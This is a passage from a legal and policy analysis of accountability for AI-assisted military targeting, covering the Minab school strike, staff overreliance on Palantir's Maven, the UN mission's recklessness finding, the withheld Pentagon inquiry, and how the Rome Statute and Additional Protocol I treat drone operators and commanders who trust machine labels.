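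The target still had to pass through the later stages, which traditionally involve lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Just Security points out that the DIA had labeled the building a naval facility, so a legal review based on that label could not have revealed the error. A ship's crew firing at a set of coordinates had even less chance of finding the error.

Several people were therefore involved before the launch, but most of them were probably relying on the old label. Their agreement was weak evidence that the target was military. The matching reports from two Patriot batteries before the loss of the F/A-18 were similarly weak evidence.

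### The warnings that staff expected from Maven

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind each potential target. It is not clear why they expected this.

When Maven displays a target without a warning, a person with this belief will conclude that the software has checked the intelligence and found it up to date. If Maven was not performing that check, the lack of a warning was not evidence that the intelligence was current.

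This differs from ordinary automation complacency because Maven may have been working correctly and the staff may have misunderstood what it was supposed to do. Nobody appears to have assigned Maven the check they were relying on. The students in Skitka's flight simulator had better grounds for relying on their aid, because it was supposed to alert them to events, and the absence of an alert usually meant that nothing had happened.

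Staff may have made both kinds of overtrust error as a result. They made an error of omission if they did not look at a recent image because no warning appeared, and an error of commission if they then approved the school because it was on Maven's list of recommendations.

A spokesperson for Palantir replied that the company was not responsible for the data that went into Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They also said it was not uncommon for users of such tools to develop an understanding of them that differs from the contract.

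Palantir's reply reasonably describes who had agreed to do what, but it does not explain how the misunderstanding arose or who should have corrected it. Several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, some of them at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. If they knew that users expected warnings about stale data, they could have told those users that Maven did not provide any, but no public evidence shows that they knew. Central Command could have found out at least as easily what its own staff believed.

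A contract is also a poor way to warn users, because most of them will never read it. In the *Benavides* case, Tesla's manual did not settle whether drivers understood that Autopilot might not prevent a collision. Central Command would face a similar question about what its training had taught staff to expect from Maven.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag problems a human reviewer may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check was technically possible before the strike, although it does not prove that omitting it was negligent. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later repairs as proof of negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them.

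Because the new functions now give staff a real reason to expect warnings, staff may look even less closely at a target that Maven has not flagged. To rely on the new check sensibly, they would need to know what proportion of stale records it misses.

In July, CNN reported that users had ignored warnings from military intelligence systems that the data on the target was out of date. This report and the previous account could both be true if the warnings appeared somewhere other than Maven, or if different people saw them.

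The two accounts imply different levels of fault. Someone who wrongly assumed that Maven would warn them may have been negligent, while someone who read a warning about this site and went ahead without checking was aware of a risk and may have been reckless.

### Whether people or AI caused the error

In the first weeks of the investigation, officials thought an AI system was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Just Security. They were probably right in the sense that people had labelled the site, failed to update the record, cut the staff who might have reviewed it, and approved the strike.

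The human errors are hard to separate from the software, though. Just Security suggests that a tool like Maven may have "laundered" an old mistake by giving it an appearance of analytical confidence. An officer is more likely to question a ten-year-old label found in a file than the same label on a computer's list of recommended targets. Maven also made it possible to plan strikes faster than people could check them, although commanders chose to use it that way.

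The role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is even less certain. Maven reportedly incorporated Claude at the time, and a source told reporters that the US military had used the two systems to process large amounts of data during the war. That does not mean Claude assessed the Minab site. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei said a human makes the final decision.

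If Anthropic cannot find out how the military used its model, it cannot tell whether the model made a mistake that needs correcting. Outside investigators cannot tell either, because they would need records of what each system displayed to each user, and the Pentagon has not released any.

### The UN mission's finding of recklessness

The UN fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September 2026. The Human Rights Council had created the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's repression of protests, and in the same report the mission accuses the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity, so it is hard to dismiss as biased toward the Iranian government. Its investigators interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and analyses of the weapons. They wrote to the US government three times and received no reply.

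The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property. It made the same finding about a strike that day on a sports hall in Lamerd, which the United States denies carrying out.

Human Rights Watch explains that an indiscriminate attack in law includes one that is not directed at a specific military objective. The attack could therefore be indiscriminate because of the choice of target, even though a precision missile hit the building it was aimed at. This crime is distinct from deliberately attacking civilians, so the mission did not have to show that anyone wanted to hit a school.

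The finding rests partly on the mission's conclusion that the school building was the "intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. The mission considered the school clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use. *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that the mission also relied on the American failure to update the targeting databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective.

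The mission concluded from these failures that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. It also concluded that the United States "acted wilfully" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*), by which it meant recklessly. Some international tribunals have accepted that reading of "wilfully", but the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC) usually requires intent and knowledge.

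An early version of the Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, reported that the mission had found that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The later version leaves this out, so it may have been a mistake. If it were true, planners would have had a recent reason both to attack the building and to look at it.

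Awareness is the hardest part of the mission's conclusion to prove. The building's condition is strong evidence that the United States should have known it was a school, but failing to know that would be only negligence.

The mission's inference is still reasonable. Armed forces know that buildings change their use, and the United States had a well-known example in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map. Planners who use old data without looking at a recent image almost certainly know that some of it will be wrong. The inference would be stronger if investigators could show that the people who chose the target had seen the 2019 note and the warnings reported by CNN.

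However, a person can know that some records are out of date without suspecting this one, much as the flight-simulator students knew their aid could make mistakes but did not suspect a particular one. If Central Command's staff thought Maven would flag stale records, they may have believed the risk was under control. Their complacency would then count against a finding of recklessness.

The mission attributed this state of mind to "the US" without naming any individual. The US government did not cooperate with the investigation. The mission can investigate but cannot bring charges, although national or international courts can use its findings. Its standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", is also much lower than the one a criminal court would apply.

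A prosecutor would have to prove what a particular defendant knew, because a court cannot convict one officer for what a colleague knew. In a large organisation, the relevant knowledge may be divided among several people. One analyst saw in 2019 that the site had changed, someone at the DIA may have known how old the label was, and someone else chose the target. The United States as a whole may have known enough to count as reckless even if none of these people did, because a state can, at least in principle, be judged on the combined knowledge of its officials.

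The US government rejected the findings without addressing their substance. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, and a senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. Both statements could be true and the mission could still be right, because an attacker can be reckless without intending to kill civilians.

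### A breach of the law, but perhaps no individual crime

Legal analysts largely agree that the United States broke its duty to take feasible precautions. Just Security argues that this duty requires, at a minimum, reasonably current target data. The school was a fixed building in an area that satellites could photograph freely. American doctrine also requires targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources, so they cannot rely on an inherited label alone.

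The best American defence is probably the official US view that an attack is lawful if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military. Staff may well have held that belief in good faith, but it is much harder to argue that it was reasonable when a glance at a recent image would have disproved it.

The number of targets also does little to excuse a failure to check them. If checking an image took ten minutes, twenty people could have checked 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, Central Command was preparing the opening attack of a war and had some control over when it began.

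Analysts disagree more about whether anyone committed a war crime. Just Security considers a prosecution under the ICC's treaty unlikely to succeed, because nobody involved in the targeting appears to have known that the building was a school. It based this view on the preliminary findings, before the press reported the 2019 note and the ignored warnings.

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* is more open to a criminal case. It agrees that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but adds that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires. Lawfare similarly argues that people who acted recklessly enough may be guilty of a war crime, and says the investigation should consider whether anyone did.

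Just Security argues that a charge of dereliction of duty would be more realistic because it does not require proof that anyone meant to hit a school. Prosecutors would need to identify a particular service member who neglected a duty to keep the record current or verify the target.

Finding that person could be difficult. The DIA maintained the label, Central Command's officers turned it into coordinates, lawyers reviewed the target and a commander approved it. According to Just Security, everyone at Central Command who handled the target shared the duty to verify it. The radar crew over Iraq lost track of two helicopters because its members shared responsibility in the same way. Each defendant could say that someone else was supposed to check, or that officers routinely accepted the DIA's labels. A prosecutor's best answer would be the written doctrine, which instructs targeting officers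 not to routinely accept those labels.

The charge also applies only to people subject to military law. A court-martial could not try Hegseth for cutting the civilian-harm teams, or Palantir's staff for what they told users. It normally could not try civilian analysts at the DIA either. For the same reason, the civilian designers of the John S. McCain's touch screens could not be court-martialed.

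Just Security is also doubtful about holding commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes. It says the ICC's treaty requires a commander to have known of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but that is the test for civilian superiors. A military commander can also be liable for crimes they should have known about. That broader liability would help a prosecutor only if a subordinate had committed a war crime.

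The cuts to the civilian-harm teams are harder to fit into any of these charges. A defence secretary can usually reorganise staff, and the review the teams would have carried out was optional. But an inspector general has reported that the military no longer has the people or tools to comply with two federal laws on protecting civilians. Lawfare argues that the Minab investigation should examine whether the cuts helped make the strike possible. An inquiry that looked only at the officers who handled the target would probably miss any part the cuts played.

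### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's full investigation began in March. Officials told Reuters that it was a "15-6", an administrative inquiry that commanders can use as a basis for disciplinary action. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

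By the autumn, officials were saying the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon staff the report would not come out before the congressional elections. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. Newsweek reported on 26 November that the findings had still not been released.

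Members of Congress have tried several ways to force the Pentagon to release its report. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted it, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported another demand in July. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, and one of its articles connects the strike to the dismantling of civilian protections.

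A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing. The committee would receive the report before the public, which might never receive it. The Senate's draft contains similar language, and negotiators were still working on a final version in October.

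The elections may make more difference, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have signalled they will investigate the handling of the war, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*. A committee with subpoena powers could ask Central Command's staff why they expected Maven to warn them. It could also question Palantir and Hegseth, neither of whom a court-martial could try.

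As of early December 2026, no public report had identified anyone the military had disciplined over the strike. The UN mission has called for independent investigations and full compensation for the victims (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), but a government that has not admitted carrying out the strike is unlikely to offer either soon.

Delay also limits the available penalties. Under American military law, a commander generally has two years from an offence to impose nonjudicial punishment, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge such as dereliction of duty. For conduct in February 2026, those periods end in 2028 and 2031. If anyone failed to pass on the analyst's note in 2019, it is probably already too late to punish them.

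## The operator under the Rome Statute

The UN mission on Minab attributed recklessness to a state, whereas the International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under its treaty, the Rome Statute. The drone attack on a civilian car, despite the suitcases visible on its roof, is a useful test of the treaty because the facts are much simpler than those at Minab.

Bo noted in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that no prosecutor had yet brought a war-crimes case over an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. Any answer about an operator's liability is therefore partly a prediction, which lawyers have to base on the treaty's wording and on court judgments about ordinary weapons.

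### Whether the operator carried out an attack

The most obvious charge is under Article 8(2)(b)(i), which makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking part in the fighting. The prosecutor would have to show that the operator "directed" an attack, even though the drone found the car, chose it and fired.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that the person who uses an autonomous weapon always performs the act, even when an algorithm identifies, selects and engages the target. Criminal law is built around human actions and choices, and Gaeta rejects the theory that a machine's movements can count as its own criminal acts. On this view, a strike the user never intended is still the user's act, although it may not be a crime.

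An operator in the loop fits this reasoning well, because the drone would not have fired without their approval. Gaeta also thinks that "directing" an attack seems to cover every step in deciding on it, whereas "launching" one seems limited to the use of force. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari 2026) describes target selection as a multi-stage process that gradually narrows a pool of candidates. The operator's approval was therefore one of the decisions in that process, though it may have been only the last of many.

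An operator on the loop is a harder case. Suppose the operator switched the drone on at dawn and the car appeared at noon. Switching it on was an act, but at dawn nobody knew about the car, and criminal law generally requires the guilty state of mind to exist at the time of the act. Anything the operator noticed at noon could make the failure to stop the attack criminal, but not the earlier act of switching the drone on. If another officer switched it on, that failure is the only thing the operator did wrong. Either way, the prosecution must establish that failing to stop an attack counts as directing it.

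Under the Rome Statute, the crime of attacking civilians is complete once someone directs the attack, whether or not anyone dies. Unlike in a homicide trial, the prosecutor would not have to prove that the operator's conduct caused a death. Difficulty proving that link kept the radar crew over Iraq from being charged with negligent homicide.

### Failing to press the stop button

In most national legal systems, a person can commit a crime by failing to prevent harm they had a legal duty to prevent. Lawyers call this commission by omission. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) gives the example of someone who watches another person drown when they could easily have saved them. A lifeguard would be a clearer example, because many legal systems impose no duty to rescue on a passing stranger.

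The Rome Statute has no general rule on liability for omissions. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the drafters deleted a provision on omissions and that scholars disagree about what the deletion means. Banyal (2021), in *Revisiting Omission Liability at the ICC*, cites the scholar Kai Ambos's explanation that the delegates could not reach a consensus. A failure to agree is fairly weak evidence that states meant to exclude omissions, but a defence lawyer could reasonably argue that judges should not add a form of liability that the drafters left out.

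Bo also notes that commission by omission seems to apply only to crimes defined by a result, such as causing a death. The Rome Statute defines unlawful attacks by conduct, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone died, but it is harder to convict an operator who only failed to intervene.

If the judges accepted omissions, they would have to find that the operator had a duty to stop the attack. The most likely source of that duty is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. Under its duty to take feasible precautions, an attack must be suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Bo reads this duty as binding the people who carry out an attack, including the operator of an autonomous weapon, but concedes that monitoring an attack is arguably different from carrying it out.

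Bo (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, offers another basis for the duty. In many national systems, someone who supervises a dangerous thing, such as a weapon, must keep it from harming others. This rule fits the job of an operator on the loop better than rules written for people who plan attacks.

The operator must also have been able to stop the attack. Bo quotes the scholars Sassòli and Quintin, who argue that this depends on whether precautions were possible in practice rather than on authority under the rules. An operator with five minutes and a clear picture could therefore be guilty by omission, but one with two seconds and no video could not, whatever the job description said.

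This is fair to operators, but it means an armed force could protect them from prosecution by giving them less control. Bo's *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) therefore treats human control as a precondition for holding anyone responsible and calls for a treaty that would require it.

In the 2020 article, Bo also suggests that focusing on omissions makes a defendant's state of mind easier to assess, because the court can examine a human decision instead of an unpredictable machine. This is true of an operator who saw the suitcases and did nothing, but it does not help with one who never noticed them. Knut Dörmann holds that failing to suspend an attack is a war crime only if the failure shows an intent to attack civilians. Even if a court fully accepted Bo's argument about omissions, the prosecutor would still have to prove the inattentive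 operator's intent.

### Intent and knowledge

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different requirement. It defines these terms separately for a person's conduct, its consequences, and the surrounding circumstances.

- For conduct, intent means that the person meant to do it. The operator who pressed "approve" clearly did.
- For a consequence, intent means that the person meant to cause it or was aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events.
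- For a circumstance, such as whether the people in the car are civilians, knowledge means being aware that it exists.

The Elements of Crimes, an official supplement to the Rome Statute, requires that the attacker intended civilians to be the object of the attack. An operator who believed a label that wrongly identified civilians as soldiers would have meant to attack soldiers, and would therefore lack that intent.

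Suspicion is usually not enough either. In 2009, ICC judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba held that awareness must be close to certainty. They excluded *dolus eventualis*, a standard in some legal systems that covers a person who foresees a possible harm and goes ahead anyway. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the court reaffirmed this narrow approach in the case of Germain Katanga. Bo considers recklessness excluded but says opinions still differ on *dolus eventualis*, so a prosecutor could try the argument.

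Judges can infer intent and knowledge from the circumstances, without a confession. According to Coco, ICC judges have in several judgments treated the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence that the attacker meant to hit civilians. The attacker must still have known that civilians were there. One mislabelled car would be weak evidence of that knowledge, but the evidence would be much stronger if a unit kept approving every label after weeks of reports about dead civilians.

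It is less clear whether the court can punish an indiscriminate attack that was not meant to hit civilians. The Rome Statute has no separate crime for such attacks. Bo says the ICC has treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, most recently in the Bosco Ntaganda case. Gaeta thinks that if there was no intent to attack civilians, the treaty allows punishment only when the harm is disproportionate. If Gaeta is right, the UN mission's finding on Minab could not support an ICC charge on its own.

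Scholars also disagree about an operator who recognises a civilian car and does not want anyone in it to die, but lets the attack continue because stopping it would reveal the drone's position. Bo holds that the crime covers such cases, where the operator is practically certain that civilians will be hit. Coco notes that Ambos would require an aim of harming civilians. Bo's view seems better, because the operator knew what the drone was attacking and chose to let it continue.

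### Excessive harm to civilians

A weapon might strike a military truck after its software failed to detect a family standing beside it. An attack on a military target can still be a crime under Article 8(2)(b)(iv) if the attacker knows it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

An operator who never noticed the family did not know about the harm. Even an operator who did notice may not have the knowledge this crime requires. Under the general rule in the Elements of Crimes, a defendant need not have personally made a value judgment such as "excessive". Footnote 37 makes an exception for this crime, requiring that the attacker actually judged the harm excessive. Coco argues that an operator affected by automation bias will probably not have made that judgment.

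If the footnote is taken literally, an operator who weighs the family's lives against one truck, decides that the attack would be excessive and continues is guilty, but one who sees the family and gives them no thought may not be. Judges could avoid this result in some cases by inferring what the operator must have concluded. If the video clearly showed ten children next to a single parked truck, an operator's claim never to have considered the harm excessive would be hard to believe.

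The charge also applies only in international armed conflicts. Gaeta points out that the Rome Statute's list of crimes for non-international conflicts does not include excessive incidental harm. An operator fighting a rebel group inside the country could not face this charge at the ICC, even if the facts were otherwise the same.

### An honest mistake

Article 32 covers mistakes of fact but adds very little to Article 30, because a mistake excludes responsibility only if it negates the required mental element. Some scholars consider the provision redundant for that reason. The prosecutor has to prove knowledge, so the operator does not need a special excuse.

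The mistake has to concern something that matters to the crime. If the operator meant to kill one civilian and the drone attacked another, the mistake would be no defence, because the operator still intended to attack a civilian. Mistaking a civilian car for a military truck is different, since attacking the truck would have been lawful.

Coco's main conclusion is therefore that an honest belief in the machine's output, however unreasonable, rules out intent and knowledge. It can also rule out recklessness, because the operator never saw the risk. Only a standard that covers unnoticed risks, such as negligence or a very broad definition of recklessness, would apply to an operator who trusted the drone completely.

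This reading of the treaty is convincing, but it protects only operators who believed the label, and general evidence of automation bias does not prove that a particular operator believed it.

This conclusion also affects commanders, because Article 28 makes them liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that neither the machine nor an operator without the required intent meets this condition.

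### Wilful blindness

The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed reading "knowledge" in Article 30 more broadly, to include wilful blindness. Coco uses another scholar's definition of wilful blindness, under which a person realised that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it in order to be able to deny knowing it.

Suppose a colleague tells the drone's operator that the vehicle looks like a family car, and the operator closes the video window before approving the strike. It would be absurd if closing the window improved the operator's legal position, and McFarland's reading would prevent that result.

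However, the reading would cover few operators who trust the drone too much. Knowing the drone's general error rate would seldom be enough. If one label in ten is wrong, as the Israeli army reportedly found with Lavender, each label is still probably right, so the operator has not realised that an error is highly probable. The reading also excludes an operator who ignores the video out of boredom, because they are not trying to make it possible to deny knowledge later.

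Treating a wilfully blind operator as knowing that the car was civilian might not be enough for a conviction because, as Coco points out, the operator could still lack the intent to make civilians the object of the attack. As of Coco's 2023 article, no ICC judgment had adopted McFarland's reading.

### The broader standard in Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I has its own list of serious crimes, which states that have joined it must punish. One of them is "wilfully" attacking civilians and causing death or serious injury. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty, "wilfully" includes recklessness, meaning that someone is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen.

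The operator who sees the suitcases, suspects an error and approves the attack anyway would probably meet this standard, but would have a good chance of acquittal at the ICC. Additional Protocol I also makes it easier to charge an operator who failed to press the stop button, because Article 86 requires states to act against serious violations that result from a failure to perform a duty. The Protocol's crime is defined by a result, which is death or serious injury. That removes one of Bo's objections to liability for omissions, but the prosecutor must prove that the attack caused the death or injury.

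The broader standard still does not cover an operator who never suspected anything. The commentary excludes ordinary negligence, which it describes as the case of a person who "acts without having his mind on the act or its consequences". Although the commentary was written long before anyone supervised an armed drone, this describes automation complacency well.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a UN court for crimes from the wars of the 1990s, adopted the broader standard in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The trial judges accepted in 2003 that recklessness was enough, and the appeal judges used the same definition in 2006.

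One phrase in the trial judgment, as Gaeta quotes it, seems to make it enough that the attacker "should have been aware" of the victims' civilian status. Read literally, this would cover an operator who had time to look at the video but never did. Gaeta, however, understands the tribunal to have required intent to attack and recklessness about who the victims were.

Gaeta's reading is safer because the judges were considering a long campaign against the people of a city and had no reason to decide what happens when a soldier honestly relies on a machine. A prosecutor in a national court could cite the phrase, but a defence lawyer could reply that the same judgment defines wilfulness to exclude mere carelessness.

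### How three facts change the result

*The operator had been warned about errors.* A general warning that the software sometimes makes mistakes proves little about whether the operator saw a risk in a particular attack, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator showed. A specific warning would help a prosecutor much more. If trainers had told the operator that the software confuses loaded civilian cars with military trucks, the suitcases should have reminded the operator of that warning, and it would be harder to believe that the operator saw no risk.

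Even a specific warning shows only that the operator knew of a type of error, not that they recognised it this time, so it does not prove knowledge under the Rome Statute. The warning is stronger evidence of recklessness under Additional Protocol I, and stronger still of negligence, because a reasonable person who had heard it would have checked the roof.

*Contrary information was on the screen.* The law treats information the operator saw very differently from information the screen displayed but the operator did not see. An operator who never looked at the suitcases did not know about them, but one who zoomed in on the roof, paused and then approved the attack almost certainly did. Recordings of those actions could be the most important evidence at trial.

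Seeing the suitcases still might not amount to knowledge. Suppose the drone labels 1,000 vehicles as military trucks, but 50 of them are civilian cars. If 30 of the civilian cars carry suitcases on the roof and only 10 of the 950 real trucks do, a vehicle with suitcases is civilian three times out of four. An operator who understands this and fires anyway takes a grave risk, but a 75% chance is not close to certainty, so the ICC's approach in *Bemba* could still lead to an acquittal.

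The operator would have a much weaker case under Additional Protocol I, which also requires attackers to presume that a person or object is civilian in cases of doubt. Bo and colleagues caution that not all states accept this presumption as binding on everyone and that the amount of doubt needed to trigger it is unsettled. Still, three chances in four would be enough to trigger it on any sensible view.

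Whether the operator had time to look matters most for negligence and for liability by omission. It does not directly affect whether the operator knew the car was civilian. Someone who ignores a clear image for five minutes is more careless than someone who ignores it for five seconds, but may not know any more about what it shows.

The time an operator had can still affect what a court believes. An operator who was recorded watching the car for five minutes can't easily claim not to have noticed the suitcases. But if the operator spent those minutes looking at a phone, that supports a charge of negligence and weakens the evidence of knowledge.

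A prosecutor with all three facts would have a good case for recklessness and some chance of persuading ICC judges that the operator actually knew. If the prosecutor has none of them, the operator should avoid conviction under every standard considered here. The hardest cases are those where the operator had a general warning, a clear picture and plenty of time, but there is no evidence that they looked.

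### Whether machines make the gap any larger

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer who has advised the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, doubts that these problems are unique to machines (Heller 2023). He argues that human soldiers who make honest mistakes also go unpunished. A soldier does not commit a war crime by attacking a vehicle he sincerely believes is an enemy tank, or by firing a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller thinks a gap in responsibility is a reason to object to autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists for human soldiers. He expects these weapons to eventually misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, which would make the gap smaller.

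This is right about the law of mistake, since Articles 30 and 32 treat an operator who trusted a label the same way as a soldier who trusted their own eyes. Past cases also support Heller's point about impunity. When an American gunship destroyed the hospital in Kunduz, people chose the target, and nobody faced a criminal trial. Drake, in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses that strike to argue for the opposite policy, a ban on developing such weapons until someone can define the point at which the loss of responsibility outweighs their military value.

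Bo, replying to Heller in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. Armed forces often use the word "mistake" for failures throughout a targeting process, and prosecutions are rare because of a lack of political will as well as the law. The lack of punishment for human errors may therefore be a reason to improve accountability for both kinds of error.

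Bo also objects to comparing humans with machines as if they worked separately. Programmers choose what counts as a target, the software ranks the candidates, and an operator approves one of them. When the drone attacks a family car, it may be impossible to say whether the error was human or mechanical. There is also no reliable figure for how often human soldiers misidentify targets, so nobody can yet show that machines would do better.

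Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that the comparison between autonomous weapons and soldiers is an empirical matter, and that a state wanting to use such a weapon should have to show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do. Heller adds that automation bias is harmful only when the machine is wrong, and that when the machine is right the greater danger is a human who distrusts it. This is a fair point about which weapons to use, but it does not settle who should be held responsible when the machine is wrong, and Heller does not return to the accountability gap in the rejoinder.

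The two sides may be measuring the gap differently. Suppose soldiers hit 100 wrong targets, and in 20 of those cases somebody was culpable enough to convict. Machines doing the same work hit 50, but no operator suspected anything, so nobody is guilty. The number of wrongful strikes without a guilty person falls from 80 to 50, which supports Heller, but their share of all wrongful strikes rises from 80% to 100%, which supports the critics. Someone concerned mainly with saving lives would prefer the machines, though a bereaved family would have less chance of seeing anyone convicted.

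Heller's examples also do not capture how software changes who is subject to the law of war crimes. A soldier who mistakes a car for a tank is on the battlefield and subject to that law, but the people who built software that makes the same mistake are usually beyond its reach. Gaeta explains that a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and programmers generally work in peacetime with no particular war in mind. Bo has argued elsewhere that some programmers could be liable, but this remains untested. A software flaw is also likely to exist in every identical drone, so the same unpunished error can happen many times.

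Bo expects future cases to focus more on omissions and foreseeable risks. Bo also worries that courts will blame the nearest operator for failures that began elsewhere, as has happened to pilots and drivers. At the ICC, the operator seems more likely to be acquitted, because Article 30 protects careless operators as well as those blamed for others' failures. Unfair blame is a greater danger in military and national courts that can convict for negligence, and the danger would grow if states created a new international crime based on negligence.

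The table shows the likely results for an operator who approved the strike on the civilian car, assuming people in it died. The ICC could convict an operator who merely failed to stop the drone only if the judges also accepted liability for omissions. The last column applies only where national law makes a negligent attack a crime.

| The operator's state of mind | Attacking civilians under the Rome Statute | Wilful attack under Additional Protocol I | Negligence offence |
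|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the car was civilian and wanted to kill the people in it | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knew the car was civilian but approved for another reason | Probably guilty, though Ambos would require an aim of harming civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
| Thought the car was very probably civilian and avoided checking in order to deny knowing | Probably not guilty, unless judges adopt McFarland's reading and also find intent | Guilty, because reckless | Guilty |
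| Suspected an error and approved anyway | Probably not guilty | Guilty, because reckless | Guilty |
| Had time to look, never looked and suspected nothing | Not guilty | Probably not guilty, despite the "should have been aware" wording in *Galić* | Guilty if the carelessness was serious enough |
| Checked carefully and made a reasonable mistake | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

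## The commander who relied on operators and machines

If the ICC would probably acquit an operator who never looked at the video, a prosecutor may turn to the commander. Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about. The "should have known" standard is one of the few in international criminal law that cover negligence, which is usually the most a prosecutor can prove against someone who trusted a machine too much.

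Spadaro observes that prosecutors have often used command responsibility when they could not prove a leader's direct part in a crime. Some scholars now propose it as a way to close the responsibility gap. But the doctrine developed to deal with soldiers who murder, rape and loot, and it is hard to apply when an operator has made a mistake.

### What a prosecutor must prove

Under Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor has to establish four things about a military commander:

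- The commander had effective control over the forces, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish their crimes.
- The forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
- The commander knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that they were committing such crimes or about to.
- The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities.

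Article 86(2) of Additional Protocol I is similar but words the knowledge requirement differently. Superiors are responsible if they knew of a subordinate's breach or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 4)*, also treats this as a "should have known" test, but the difference in wording can decide a case.

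Courts have read the two standards differently, as Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) explain in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, whose standard was close to the Protocol's, required some available information that would have put the commander on notice. In 2009, ICC judges in the *Bemba* case said that Article 28 goes further and requires commanders to find out what their troops are doing, even if no information has reached them.

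| What the commander had | Article 86(2) | Article 28(a) |
|---|---|---|
| A report of crimes, which the commander read | Enough | Enough |
| The same report, left unread | Probably enough, since the Yugoslav tribunal did not require the commander to have read it | Enough |
| No report, because the commander never asked for one | Probably not enough | Enough if a reasonable commander would have asked |

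The bottom row is the most relevant to automated weapons. If nobody reviews the drones' logs, the commander receives no bad news. That ignorance may protect the commander under the Protocol but could count as negligence at the ICC. The trial judges in *Bemba* later left the point undecided, so the stricter reading rests on the 2009 decision.

### Yamashita and Bemba

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. According to Pyle, those forces killed an estimated 35,000 civilians. Yamashita was charged with failing to control his troops, not with ordering the killings. He argued that he had not known about them and that American attacks had wrecked his communications.

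An American military commission sentenced him to death. The commission said it was absurd to treat a commander as a murderer because one soldier commits a murder. But it held that a commander could be criminally liable where such crimes were widespread and he made no effective attempt to discover and control them.

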